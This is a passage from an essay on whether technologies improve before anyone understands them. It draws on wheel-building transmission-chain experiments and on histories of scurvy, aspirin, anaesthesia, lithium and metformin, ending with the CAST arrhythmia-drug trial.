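In the group without a theory, four of the 40 people wrote an inertia theory before they had seen the wheel roll, and 17 did so afterwards. Some people therefore learned about one of the two variables from a few minutes of practice, but none of the 40 worked out both. Of the 40 people given the misleading theory, 12 still believed it after five attempts, although they had good reason to drop it and could check it against the speeds they saw. Their wheels improved anyway, which is consistent with Nelson's point that a practice can be decent even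 when the theory accompanying it is false.

Something similar has happened to professional engineers. Derex and colleagues recount that designers of early aircraft gas turbines fixed each blade to its disc too close to the part of the blade that sits in the hot gas. Heat flowed into the disc, so engineers had to make it from a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to solve the problem by lengthening the distance between the attachment and the hot part of the blade.

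### The dispute with the Lyon group

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists in Lyon, read the Lille result as a challenge to their view. In *The elephant in the room* (2020), they argue that theories of how technology accumulates concentrate on social skills such as imitation and teaching, and neglect people's ability to reason about physical objects. They call this ability technical reasoning, which is mostly wordless and lets people apply what they have learned from one object to another. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* proposes that, if this view is right, people who learn a technique from others reconstruct it for themselves, whereas the rival account holds that they copy it blindly.

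The Lyon group doubted the Lille test because its "no difference" answer was never correct, as *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains. Students who assumed that the three answers were right about equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time and been wrong each time. So the group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that answer, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their results, published in 2021, both understanding and speed rose along the chains. People who had used the wheel also understood it better than the control group did, even when nobody had passed anything on to them.

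The objection to the test is fair, but it doesn't explain the disagreement very well. An answer that is always wrong lowers everybody's score. If everyone lost a third of their marks this way, a real rise would look a third smaller, but it would still be a rise. Among other changes, the Lyon group had also altered the length of the test, put men and women in the same chains, and dropped the payment for fast wheels.

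A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the wheel experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They tested people on the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, but removed the "no difference" answer. Scores on this test rose slightly along the chains, but people with higher scores did not build faster wheels. The team also marked each person's written theory from 0 to 4. These marks rose by about 0.4 per person over the first four places in the chain, and people with higher marks tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the pairs test was flawed from the start, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pairs of them.

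That conclusion may be right, but their theory marks have problems too. Everyone after the first person had read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement in marks may come from reused wording. Speed and theory marks also both rose along the chain, so they would tend to be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Most importantly, participants in Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg could do well without understanding a mechanism. Someone who has noticed that wheels with their weights near the axle tend to win can pick the winner and write a good theory without knowing why such wheels speed up sooner. So even the Lyon result is about people learning useful regularities.

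Defenders of the Lille result answered Osiurak and Reynaud before the Lyon wheel results came out. They pointed out that Derex and Boyd had argued only that improvement need not depend on how well individuals understand the device, not that reasoning plays no role. They also warned that laboratory devices are unrealistically easy to work out by looking at them, and doubted that anyone could build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin without learning from others. The Lyon result does not refute Derex and Boyd's claim, because speed and understanding can rise together without speed depending on understanding.

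### Removing the chance to understand

Saral and colleagues tested whether improvement depends on reasoning by taking away some people's means of reasoning. Their online experiment had 900 participants, in chains of five. Some watched a simulated wheel roll. Others saw only four sliders and a payoff, although the same physics determined the payoffs. For the rest, the researchers gave each of the 20,736 settings a random payoff, so knowing the payoff of one setting didn't help predict another's.

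Payoffs rose along the chains in all three conditions. In the condition with random payoffs, they rose by about 1.3 pence per person, out of a maximum of 40 pence. Participants in that condition had nothing to understand, but they still improved by keeping the settings that happened to pay well.

People whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned about 11 pence more than those with random payoffs, but part of this advantage was luck, because beginners like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels always rolled in this task. Those wheels paid 22.6 pence on average, against 8.4 for the others. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which one weight was twice as heavy as the rest and the slowest wheel that still rolled paid best. The advantage shrank to about 4 pence, and most of it came in the first three generations. After that, people's rough ideas led them towards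 settings where many wheels didn't roll. People who could watch the wheel didn't earn more than people with anonymous sliders in either experiment, which fits poorly with the view that reasoning about physical objects is a special ability that drives improvement.

The random condition also shows why blind search slows down. If a person tries settings at random and keeps the best, the chance that the next attempt beats all *n* earlier ones is about 1 in *n* + 1. That is one in six after five attempts and one in 26 after 25. Mokyr predicts this kind of slowdown for techniques that nobody understands. The result is also limited as evidence about the inevitability claim, because progress in this experiment must end at the best of the 20,736 settings.

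Blind search sometimes achieves less than this. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) had 1,243 people try to invent tools by combining items, such as a branch and a sharp stone. Some saw pictures of the items, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same hidden rules. People with symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others in their group. They probably did worse than people in the slider task because success was rarer. Many slider settings yield some reward, but very few combinations of items produce a tool, so a group that tries them at random finds little to keep.

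The people with pictures had ordinary knowledge of what things are for, such as that sharp stones cut. Yaman and colleagues distinguish this from knowing a mechanism. Their experiment is good evidence that hard searches need some knowledge to guide them, but that knowledge can be as shallow as most of what Mokyr counts in an epistemic base.

Trial and error sometimes produces a rule that people can state. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game of ten moves through a network of rewards and penalties. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach moves worth 400 points each. People avoid losses, and only one of the 600 who played in all-human populations discovered this strategy. A learning program found it within five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.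 In 15 other populations, three such programs joined five people, but only in the first of five generations. In nine of these populations, people were still using the strategy in the last generation.

About 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation of these populations also described the strategy in writing. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so each person was describing what they had seen and done. They did far better than the people in the wheel experiment, where none of the 40 without a theory arrived at the correct one. But the network strategy is a single rule that anyone can see in another player's moves, whereas the wheel requires people to balance two properties they can't see.

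### Bows and manioc

Hadza men in northern Tanzania have a lifetime to learn about their bows, while students given an unfamiliar wheel have only minutes. Boys begin copying their elders' bow-making at about three, and over 95% of the men own a bow. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Boyd, interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat further from the bow.

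The bow-makers knew how some changes to a bow would affect it but not how others would, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom instead of performance. Older men did not know more than younger ones. This is the best evidence here that long practice alone need not bring understanding, although interviews at a single time can't show what each man learned over his life. The researchers also didn't measure whether Hadza bows are still improving. If the bows are not improving, they don't count against the inevitability claim, just as Nelson's schools don't. Harris stressed that the bow-makers had causal knowledge of some key features.

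Manioc, a root crop, is a similar case. Many varieties release cyanide unless prepared properly, and cooks have handed down long preparation methods without knowing the reason for each step. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts this but points out that such knowledge works only while conditions stay the same. A cook who has to use a different plant or different equipment can't tell which steps are safe to skip.

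### From a chain of five to a field

These experiments show that people can improve a device without coming to understand it better. They provide much less evidence about whether understanding comes later. A Lille chain made 25 attempts in all, and each student's session took about twenty minutes. Even a simple controlled experiment, changing each of the four weights separately, would have used all five of a student's attempts, one for comparison and four for the changes. Students were also paid according to the speed of every wheel, so those who experimented to learn risked earning less.

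A correct theory can also be lost as it passes along a chain. In the 2025 wheel experiment, 45% of the people who received the correct theory wrote it down at the end. If every handover in a chain went like that, a correct theory from the first person would reach the fifth person's notes about 4% of the time (0.45⁴), unless somebody rediscovered it. These experiments measure the average person's understanding, which matters much less in a field, where one person who finds the explanation can publish it for everyone. Similarly, Saral and colleagues write that with one person per generation, a single poor performer can lose the improvements others made to the device. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that improvements accumulate more readily in larger or partly connected groups, and where people can teach or talk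 to each other.

The students also had no instruments beyond a timer and no colleague assigned to explain the wheel while they raced it. In Gothenburg, some were so absorbed in the screen where they set the weights that they did not at first notice the real wheel a metre away. None of these experiments ran a fairer test of the conditional claim, which would give some groups a way to measure inertia, or pay one member solely for a correct explanation, and then compare how often each group explained the wheel correctly.

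## Case histories of medical treatments that worked before they were explained

Unlike the students in Lille, medical researchers have had plenty of time and good laboratories, and explaining how treatments work is their job. Doctors used citrus fruit, aspirin, general anaesthetics, lithium and metformin successfully before anyone could explain how they worked, and researchers have since explained some of them much better than others. The four questions about the balloon apply to each treatment: whether it works, what it acts on, how that produces the effect, and whether the explanation predicts the result of something nobody has tried.

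### Scurvy

Sailors who spent months without fresh food used to get scurvy. Their gums swelled and turned purple, their teeth came loose, and many of them died. The cause is a lack of vitamin C, which the human body needs but can't make.

In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could find. He kept them in the same part of the ship and on the same diet, and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was soon well enough to nurse the rest. For a trial of only twelve patients, this was very clear evidence that the fruit worked.

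The remedy was in use before Lind tested it. Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, describes four ships that left England for Bombay in 1600. The crew of one had lemon juice every day and stayed healthy, while 105 men on the other three died of scurvy. Lind also had no theory to guide his choice of six treatments. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, calls the trial "controlled empiricism" and imagines Lind choosing instead from the eleven scurvy cures in a popular book of remedies that John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, had published. Hughes picks six that all contain plenty of vitamin C, such as nettle juice and cress. If Lind had tested those six, all twelve men would almost certainly have recovered, and he would have had no reason to prefer lemons.

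According to *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002), Lind thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, which gave him no way of telling what might spoil the cure. Fresh fruit rots at sea, so he recommended heating the juice for hours until it thickened into a syrup, which he said would keep for years. Hughes made the syrup to Lind's recipe and found that half of the vitamin C was lost during heating and 87% was gone after four weeks in storage. Gooseberries bottled Lind's way had none left after five weeks. Lind had promised to confirm everything by experience, but he can hardly have tested these products on patients.

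The weak syrup helped delay the cure. The navy didn't issue lemon juice regularly until 1795, and Ulrich Tröhler, writing for the James Lind Library, thinks officials had decent reasons for waiting, at least at first. They received many suggestions about scurvy, and the syrup disappointed people who tried it. Captain Cook, who lost only one man to disease on his second voyage, recommended a malt drink, though his crew also ate fresh vegetables whenever they could get them ashore. Naval surgeons gradually changed official opinion by counting cases, and a voyage to Madras on which lemon juice kept the men free of scurvy finally persuaded the Admiralty. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810.

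Then, around 1860, the navy unknowingly lost the cure when it replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. Maciej Cegłowski explains on his blog, Idle Words (2010), that the change looked harmless because people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits, and many believed that acid prevented scurvy, which would have made the sourer limes even better. Steamships had shortened most voyages so much that few crews needed any protection, so the loss went unnoticed until 1875, when men on an Arctic expedition fell ill despite their lime juice. An expedition that sailed with lemon juice in 1850 had stayed almost free of scurvy for two years. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), by Harriette Chick and her colleagues, reported animal tests in which fresh lime juice had only about a quarter of the potency of lemon juice and preserved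 lime juice was useless.

Like the cooks who prepare manioc, the Admiralty couldn't tell which changes were safe. Wealthy parents in the late nineteenth century couldn't either. They heated cow's milk to protect their babies from infection, but the heat also destroyed the vitamin C, and some of the babies got scurvy.

The failure of lime juice discredited the idea that scurvy came from a lack of fresh fruit and vegetables. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, men who ate fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed well, while the ship's crew ate tinned and salted meat, took lime juice every day, and got scurvy. Some doctors concluded that bacteria in badly preserved meat produced a poison. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because bacteria had recently turned out to cause several other diseases and the theory correctly predicted that fresh meat would prevent scurvy.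 (Fresh meat contains vitamin C, but few people would have guessed that it shared an ingredient with lemons.) On Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, medical staff inspected every tin, but the men still got scurvy. Scott suspected that the poison could cause the disease in amounts too small to taste or smell. As Idle Words points out, the explorers had realized that an undetectable substance in food determined who got sick, but they thought it was something to avoid.

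The decisive experiment on scurvy came out of research on another disease, beriberi. The Norwegian government, worried about "ship beriberi" among its sailors, asked for an investigation. Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich already had pigeons with beriberi and wanted an animal closer to humans, so they fed guinea pigs on grain. To their great surprise, according to ChemistryViews' *The Discovery of Vitamin C*, the guinea pigs got scurvy instead. Guinea pigs, like people and monkeys, can't make their own vitamin C, but pigeons can. After Holst and Frølich published their results in 1907, other researchers could produce scurvy on purpose and add one food at a time to see which cured it.

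During the First World War, Chick and others at the Lister Institute in London gave groups of guinea pigs different amounts of each food to find the smallest daily dose that protected them from scurvy. The animals needed about 1.5 grams of raw cabbage, but about 20 millilitres of carrot juice. Chick credits such animal experiments with making the evidence trustworthy after centuries of confusion. But even experiments on an animal that can get scurvy can mislead. Earlier experimenters had fed tinned or fresh meat to a few monkeys, which normally live on fruit. The monkeys died within days, much too fast for scurvy, and the experimenters assumed that those that survived longest didn't have the disease. People took this to confirm the poison theory.

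The vitamin itself came out of another unrelated project. In 1928, Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated an acid while studying why some plants turn brown. The Science History Institute's *Albert Szent-Györgyi* describes how his colleague J. L. Svirbely tested it by giving half his guinea pigs boiled food, which lacks vitamin C, and the other half food enriched with the acid. The first group died of something like scurvy and the second flourished. Nobody had tried this before, and the result was what one would expect if scurvy came from a missing ingredient and the acid was that ingredient. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) reports that most people had accepted the deficiency theory by about 1920, though some held out until chemists identified the vitamin in 1932.

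It took longer to find out what the vitamin does. *Vitamin C*, a 2025 review, explains that an enzyme needs it to finish making collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and blood vessels together. Without the vitamin, the collagen is unstable. A 2023 review, also titled *Vitamin C*, attributes the symptoms "largely" to faulty collagen and "possibly" to a second process that affects hundreds of genes.

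None of this produced a better cure than fresh lemons, but it showed which other foods would work and how to keep them effective. A researcher in Holst's laboratory found that dried peas and beans, which are useless against scurvy, become effective once they sprout, and an army doctor in Serbia used sprouted beans to cure mild cases. (A Mr Young of the navy had recommended the same thing in 1782, on the theory that growing plants are full of a "vital principle".) Nelson calls Lind's discovery "local and empirical", and thinks most of the research that has improved treatment is like this. The Lister Institute's work also fits his description, since it showed how much of each food to eat without showing what the vitamin does in the body.

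Medical practice can get worse before anyone explains why a treatment works, as it did for decades with scurvy. While lemon juice worked, the navy had little reason to investigate why. Research picked up again when the treatment failed.

### Aspirin

In 1763 the clergyman Edward Stone reported that willow bark had reduced fever in 50 patients. *Novel Applications of NSAIDs* calls this most probably the first clinical trial, but that seems doubtful, since Lind's trial was earlier and compared several treatments. Willow bark contains a chemical relative of aspirin. In 1897 a Bayer chemist made pure acetylsalicylic acid, which the German company began selling as aspirin in 1899.

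Bayer's aspirin competed with salicylate, an older painkiller with unpleasant side effects. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* describes how other companies then used aspirin as a model, looking for drugs with a similar range of effects. They introduced phenylbutazone in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s. At the time, nobody knew how any of these drugs worked. Chemists kept finding new drugs for seventy years by comparing them with an old one, whereas Mokyr would expect a technique with such a narrow epistemic base to stall.

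In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and inflammation. This connected a range of effects to a single chemical pathway. It also explained some of aspirin's harm, because prostaglandins help protect the lining of the stomach. Jonathan Zittrain dates the explanation of aspirin to 1995, which is defensible but leaves out most of the history.

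Vane's result didn't show which molecule aspirin acts on. According to *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin*, in the mid-1970s Philip Majerus and his collaborators made aspirin with a radioactive label on its acetyl group, the part that distinguishes it from salicylate, and followed the label in proteins from platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to form clots. *Beyond COX-1* describes early experiments with labelled aspirin that found the label mainly on three proteins, only one of which became saturated at realistic doses. This suggested that this protein had a limited number of specific sites for aspirin, while the other two picked up the label more or less indiscriminately. The protein was cyclooxygenase-1, or COX-1, an enzyme that carries out an early step in making prostaglandins.

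The discovery showed what aspirin acts on and why its effect lasts. Aspirin permanently transfers its acetyl group to the enzyme. Most cells can make more of the enzyme, but platelets have no nucleus and largely can't, so aspirin disables them for the rest of their ten-day lives. A small daily dose is therefore enough to hold back clotting.

In 1991 researchers found a second form of the enzyme, COX-2, which cells make in larger amounts during inflammation. In 1995, the year Zittrain chooses, crystallographers published the structure of COX-1 after a close relative of aspirin had disabled it. They could see the attached group blocking the channel that the enzyme's raw material has to pass through. Vane had explained aspirin at the level of a pathway, Majerus at the level of a molecule, and the crystallographers at the level of that molecule's shape. A doctor would need only the first two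 explanations to decide on a dose.

Some pharmacologists still consider aspirin unexplained. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, a review from 2024, lists several further effects reported in the 2000s, including some on how cells produce energy, and concludes that the mechanism is "still unclear". That conclusion is too harsh about aspirin's effect on clotting, but it is a fairer warning that a drug with a known target may have others.

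Aspirin was sold long before anyone knew how it worked. The explanation came when biochemists who were working out what prostaglandins are, and had learned to measure them, found that aspirin interferes with them. Knowing this improved treatment. Doctors had noticed in the late 1960s that aspirin made people bleed slightly longer, but they regarded the effect as weak. Preventing clots is now the drug's main use. In patients who already have cardiovascular disease, drugs that act on platelets reduce non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25% to 30%, according to *Aspirin*. The discovery of the enzyme COX-2 had more mixed benefits. Chemists designed painkillers that are easier on the stomach because they block COX-2 and mostly spare COX-1, but the manufacturer of one of them, rofecoxib, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

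### General anaesthesia

William Morton demonstrated surgery under ether in Boston in 1846, and anybody watching could see that it worked. Explaining how it works has been much harder, partly because so many different substances have the same effect. Even xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, will make a patient unconscious.

Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed. This relationship holds over several orders of magnitude. Nerve cells have fatty membranes, so Meyer and Overton proposed that anaesthetics dissolve in the membrane and disturb it. Their correlation gives a good estimate of the potency of an untested gas, but it doesn't explain how the gas makes anyone unconscious.

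Researchers already favoured the idea that anaesthetics act on fats. Perkins-McVey (2026), in *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia*, traces this idea to early nineteenth-century chemists, who concentrated on fats when they analysed the brain. He objects to histories in which each investigator refines the last one's theory until Meyer and Overton confirm it. One theory in that sequence involved "protagon", which chemists once took to be a distinct substance in the brain but later abandoned.

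*Inhaled Anesthetics* sets out several weaknesses of the membrane theory. The correlation is only approximate, and some substances that dissolve well in fat don't work as anaesthetics. Some anaesthetics, such as isoflurane, come in two mirror-image forms that should dissolve in fat about equally well, yet one acts more strongly on certain proteins in nerve cells. One form can fit a protein better than the other, much as a glove fits only one hand. The difference is smaller in living animals than in the test tube, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

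In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb got a result more damaging to the membrane theory when they tested anaesthetics on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, in a preparation without any fat. *Touch, light, wounding* recounts that the olive-oil rule still held. Luciferase has nothing to do with human consciousness, but it evidently has a greasy pocket into which anaesthetics fit. The rule had been used to support the membrane theory for eighty years, but it supported a protein theory just as well.

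Researchers have since found plausible protein targets for anaesthetics. Many anaesthetics act on the GABA-A receptor, which quietens nerve cells, while ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor, which excites them. The evidence is very good for some injected drugs. In 2003 researchers reported on mice with one altered amino acid in the GABA-A receptor. Propofol and etomidate no longer stopped these mice from pulling a pinched paw away, which is hard to explain if the drugs work by disturbing membranes. The mutation had much less effect on the response to inhaled anaesthetics.

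The dispute about inhaled anaesthetics continues. *A Comparative Study of Common Anesthetics Propofol, Sevoflurane, Isoflurane and Ketamine*, from February 2025, still presents the membrane and protein theories as competitors. It reports that anaesthetics change artificial membranes, but that some scientists consider the changes at clinical doses too small to affect proteins in the membrane. Perkins-McVey goes further and calls the fat theory the most influential account in modern pharmacology, despite the protein theories.

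The theory that anaesthetics act on fats in the cell membrane and the theory that they act on proteins could both be partly right. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* describes one way this might work. Chloroform and isoflurane disturb fatty patches in the membrane and dislodge the enzyme phospholipase D2. The enzyme then produces a signalling fat that activates the potassium channel TREK-1, which reduces the cell's activity. If this is how anaesthetics work in patients, they act on fat first and, as a result, on the channel protein.

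Others still hope to find a single target. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, from May 2025, argues that such a regular correlation would be surprising if the drugs worked through many different proteins. It proposes that the target is microtubules, the tiny tubes that scaffold cells from within, as part of a speculative theory that consciousness depends on quantum effects. The firefly experiment weakens this argument, because luciferase follows the olive-oil rule without being the target, and other unrelated proteins may well do the same.

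As of November 2025, according to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, it was unclear which molecular targets of general anaesthetics matter most. Even a complete list wouldn't explain how changes in those molecules make a person lose consciousness. Much of the research has been motivated by curiosity about that question and, more recently, by concern that anaesthetics might harm the developing brain. The findings have so far done little to improve practice. Propofol, for instance, came from a 1970s programme that screened compounds on mice.

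### Lithium and metformin

Lithium salts help to prevent the extreme highs and lows of bipolar disorder. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade introduced lithium to modern psychiatry in 1949 for reasons that turned out to be wrong. He had found that urine from manic patients was especially poisonous to guinea pigs, and he blamed uric acid. To test this, he gave the animals a lithium salt of uric acid because it dissolves easily. They became quiet. Lithium carbonate had the same effect, so he tried lithium on about a dozen patients, with striking results.

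Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the discovery a "comedy of errors". He suspects that the guinea pigs weren't sedated but lay still because of painful ulcers, which lithium causes when injected into the abdomen. Later research has found that people with bipolar disorder do tend to have more uric acid in their blood. But *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that in one study, patients with more lithium in their blood also had more uric acid, the reverse of what Cade's theory would suggest.

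Lithium nearly disappeared from medicine. Heart patients used lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt, and many of them died of poisoning. Cade himself banned lithium from his hospital. Flame spectrometry, which measures an element by the light it gives off in a flame, kept it in use. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou used the technique to find a range of blood levels at which lithium was safe, first in dogs, and then tested the drug in patients. The technique made the treatment much safer but did not explain how lithium works.

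The first serious candidate for an explanation appeared in 1980, when Loretta Hallcher and William Sherman showed that lithium blocks an enzyme that cells need to recycle inositol, which they use to make chemical messengers. The more material the enzyme has to process, the more strongly lithium blocks it, so an overactive nerve cell might run short of messengers while a normal one did not. Michael Berridge developed this into the inositol depletion hypothesis, which would explain how lithium could calm overexcited cells without sedating the whole brain.

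In 1996 two groups independently found that lithium inhibits the enzyme GSK-3, which gave another possible explanation for lithium's effect on mood. GSK-3 acts on more than a hundred other molecules and affects the body clock and the growth of nerve cells. It could influence mood in many ways, and it is hard to say which would matter.

The evidence for both candidates is mixed. Mice that lack either of two genes in the inositol system behave as though they had been given lithium. *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* adds that valproate and carbamazepine, two unrelated drugs for bipolar disorder, also lower inositol, valproate by a different route. But Belmaker says that nobody has found a mechanism common to all the drugs that work, which include several antipsychotics, and that researchers have often failed to replicate lithium's biochemical effects. A genetic study of 40,000 people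 with bipolar disorder found no common variants of the gene for one form of GSK-3 that raised the risk of the illness. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drug can relieve an illness without acting on its cause.

Newer methods have added to the list of possible mechanisms. Researchers now grow cells from patients who respond to lithium and compare them with cells from patients who don't. In one experiment, 2,060 genes differed in activity between the two groups after treatment with lithium. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*, from July 2026, describes the drug as having several converging actions, with the inositol enzyme and GSK-3 at the centre. This may be true, but it is hard to test unless someone specifies how much each action contributes. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions*, from February 2026, says the mechanism has yet to be fully worked out.

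So far the search has not given patients a better drug. Psychiatrists tried carbamazepine and valproate for bipolar disorder with what Belmaker calls little evidence except their personal theories, and found that both drugs help. In one trial, 41% of patients on lithium and 31% on valproate stayed free of episodes, a difference he considers too small to outweigh a patient's side effects.

Metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, seems much easier to explain, because blood sugar is simple to measure and the drug also lowers it in mice. The French doctor Jean Sterne reported its use in patients in 1957. In 2000 researchers found that it slows complex I, part of the machinery cells use to make energy, and in 2001 others found that it activates AMPK, an enzyme that responds when a cell's energy runs low. Together these findings suggested that metformin lowers the liver's energy supply,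 which activates AMPK and causes the liver to release less sugar. But in 2010 a French group showed that metformin still lowered blood sugar in mice whose livers had no AMPK.

Other researchers have since proposed that metformin acts through the gut, and in 2025 a team in Texas reported that low doses fail in mice that lack a protein called Rap1 in the brain. These accounts may each hold at different doses. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* (Trapotsi, Hosseini-Gerami and Bender, 2021) cites metformin as an example of a widely used drug whose function is still unclear.

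### Comparing the delays

| Treatment | First effective use | First known target | Broadly accepted mechanism | Instrument or method behind it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus for scurvy | by 1600; trial in 1747 | enzymes that make collagen, 1960s | missing nutrient, about 1920; vitamin identified in 1932 | guinea pigs, chemical isolation | explained, with some details open |
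| Aspirin | 1899 (willow bark much earlier) | COX-1, mid-1970s | 1970s | prostaglandin measurements, radioactive labels | explained for clotting; other effects under study |
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | GABA-A receptor for some drugs, from the 1980s | none for anaesthetics as a group | purified proteins, altered mice | good evidence for some injected drugs; inhaled drugs disputed |
| Lithium | 1949 | inositol enzyme, 1980 (candidate) | none | enzyme tests, cells from patients | several candidates |
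| Metformin | 1957 | complex I, 2000 (candidate) | none | liver cells, altered mice | several candidates |

Researchers explained scurvy and aspirin once they could reproduce the relevant effect in a laboratory, in guinea pigs with bleeding gums or in platelets that stopped clumping. Nobody can reproduce bipolar disorder in a dish, and it is hard to know whether a mouse has anything like it. This fits the conditional claim, in which sharp experiments matter a great deal. Metformin fits it badly, because researchers have had a measurable effect, suitable animals and an enormous number of patients, and they still disagree about how it works. Perhaps the experiments aren't sharp enough because the drug acts on several organs at once, but that is an after-the-fact excuse unless someone can predict which drugs will have this problem.

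Aspirin was on sale for 72 years before Vane's discovery, and 185 years passed between Lind's trial and the identification of vitamin C. Anaesthetists are still waiting for an explanation after 180 years. But these five treatments are famous partly because they were mysterious for so long, and a drug that somebody explained quickly makes a less interesting story. Gerhard Domagk discovered the first sulfa drug, an early treatment for bacterial infections, in 1932, and by 1940 biochemists had worked out that such drugs stop bacteria from using a chemical they need. A collection of case histories could just as easily have included sulfa drugs instead of lithium, and the typical delay would then look much shorter. Treatments that doctors abandoned before anyone explained them are even easier to overlook.

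The number of explained treatments also depends on what counts as an explanation. Researchers have explained all five if they only need to name a molecule that the treatment affects and that could plausibly matter. But if they must trace every important effect from the molecule to the patient, they may not have fully explained any of them, since even the account of scurvy is still partly uncertain.

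## Clinical trials that tested treatments chosen for their mechanism

In the case histories, doctors found a treatment that worked and then looked for its mechanism. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, first forming a view of how a disease causes damage and then choosing a treatment that should interrupt that process. This means predicting the result of an untried intervention, the last of the four questions about the balloon. The prediction can be wrong even when every step of their reasoning sounds right.

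Randomised trials are the usual way to find out whether a treatment works. Researchers assign patients at random to either the treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy pill). If there are enough patients, the two groups will probably be similar, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, so a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

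In the 1970s and 1980s, many people who had survived a heart attack later died suddenly from abnormal heart rhythms. Survivors whose hearts often produced premature beats were at greater risk. Doctors therefore prescribed several drugs that suppressed these beats by blocking the sodium channels that heart cells use to pass on electrical signals. According to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, nobody had verified that the drugs prevented sudden death.

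The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, set out to verify this theory. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it took patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six premature beats an hour. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by the software company Veeva, says that 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987 and aimed to enrol 4,400 patients. Patients first tried the drugs knowing what they were taking, and the researchers randomised only those who responded. This gave the theory its best chance, because the drugs had already had their intended effect on everyone in the comparison. After randomisation, neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who was taking a placebo.

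In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The final analysis included 432 patients on encainide and 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide and 318 on its placebo. They had been in the trial for ten months on average.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
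|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye give a preliminary estimate that the drugs multiplied deaths from disturbed heart rhythm by 3.6. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, still quotes this figure, although the multiple based on the final counts is about 2.6. Early estimates of harm tend to be too high in trials stopped for harm, because an unusually bad run of results makes stopping more likely.

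The reasoning behind the drugs was that they suppressed premature beats, that patients with many premature beats died more often, and that suppressing the beats would therefore prevent deaths. The first two claims were true, but the third didn't follow from them. The beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not help.

That would explain why the drugs were useless, but not why they killed people. The usual explanation for the deaths is that blocking sodium channels slows the heart's electrical signal. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can circle back into tissue it has already passed through and start a lethal rhythm. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, also attributes the deaths to scars and remaining poor blood supply. But in 1991 the investigators said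 the mechanism was unknown, and a circling signal doesn't obviously account for the additional patients who died of shock after another heart attack.

A doctor could hardly have discovered this by watching patients. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor would have seen the premature beats disappear and no sign of harm until a patient died. Even then, the death would not have seemed unusual in someone with a damaged heart.

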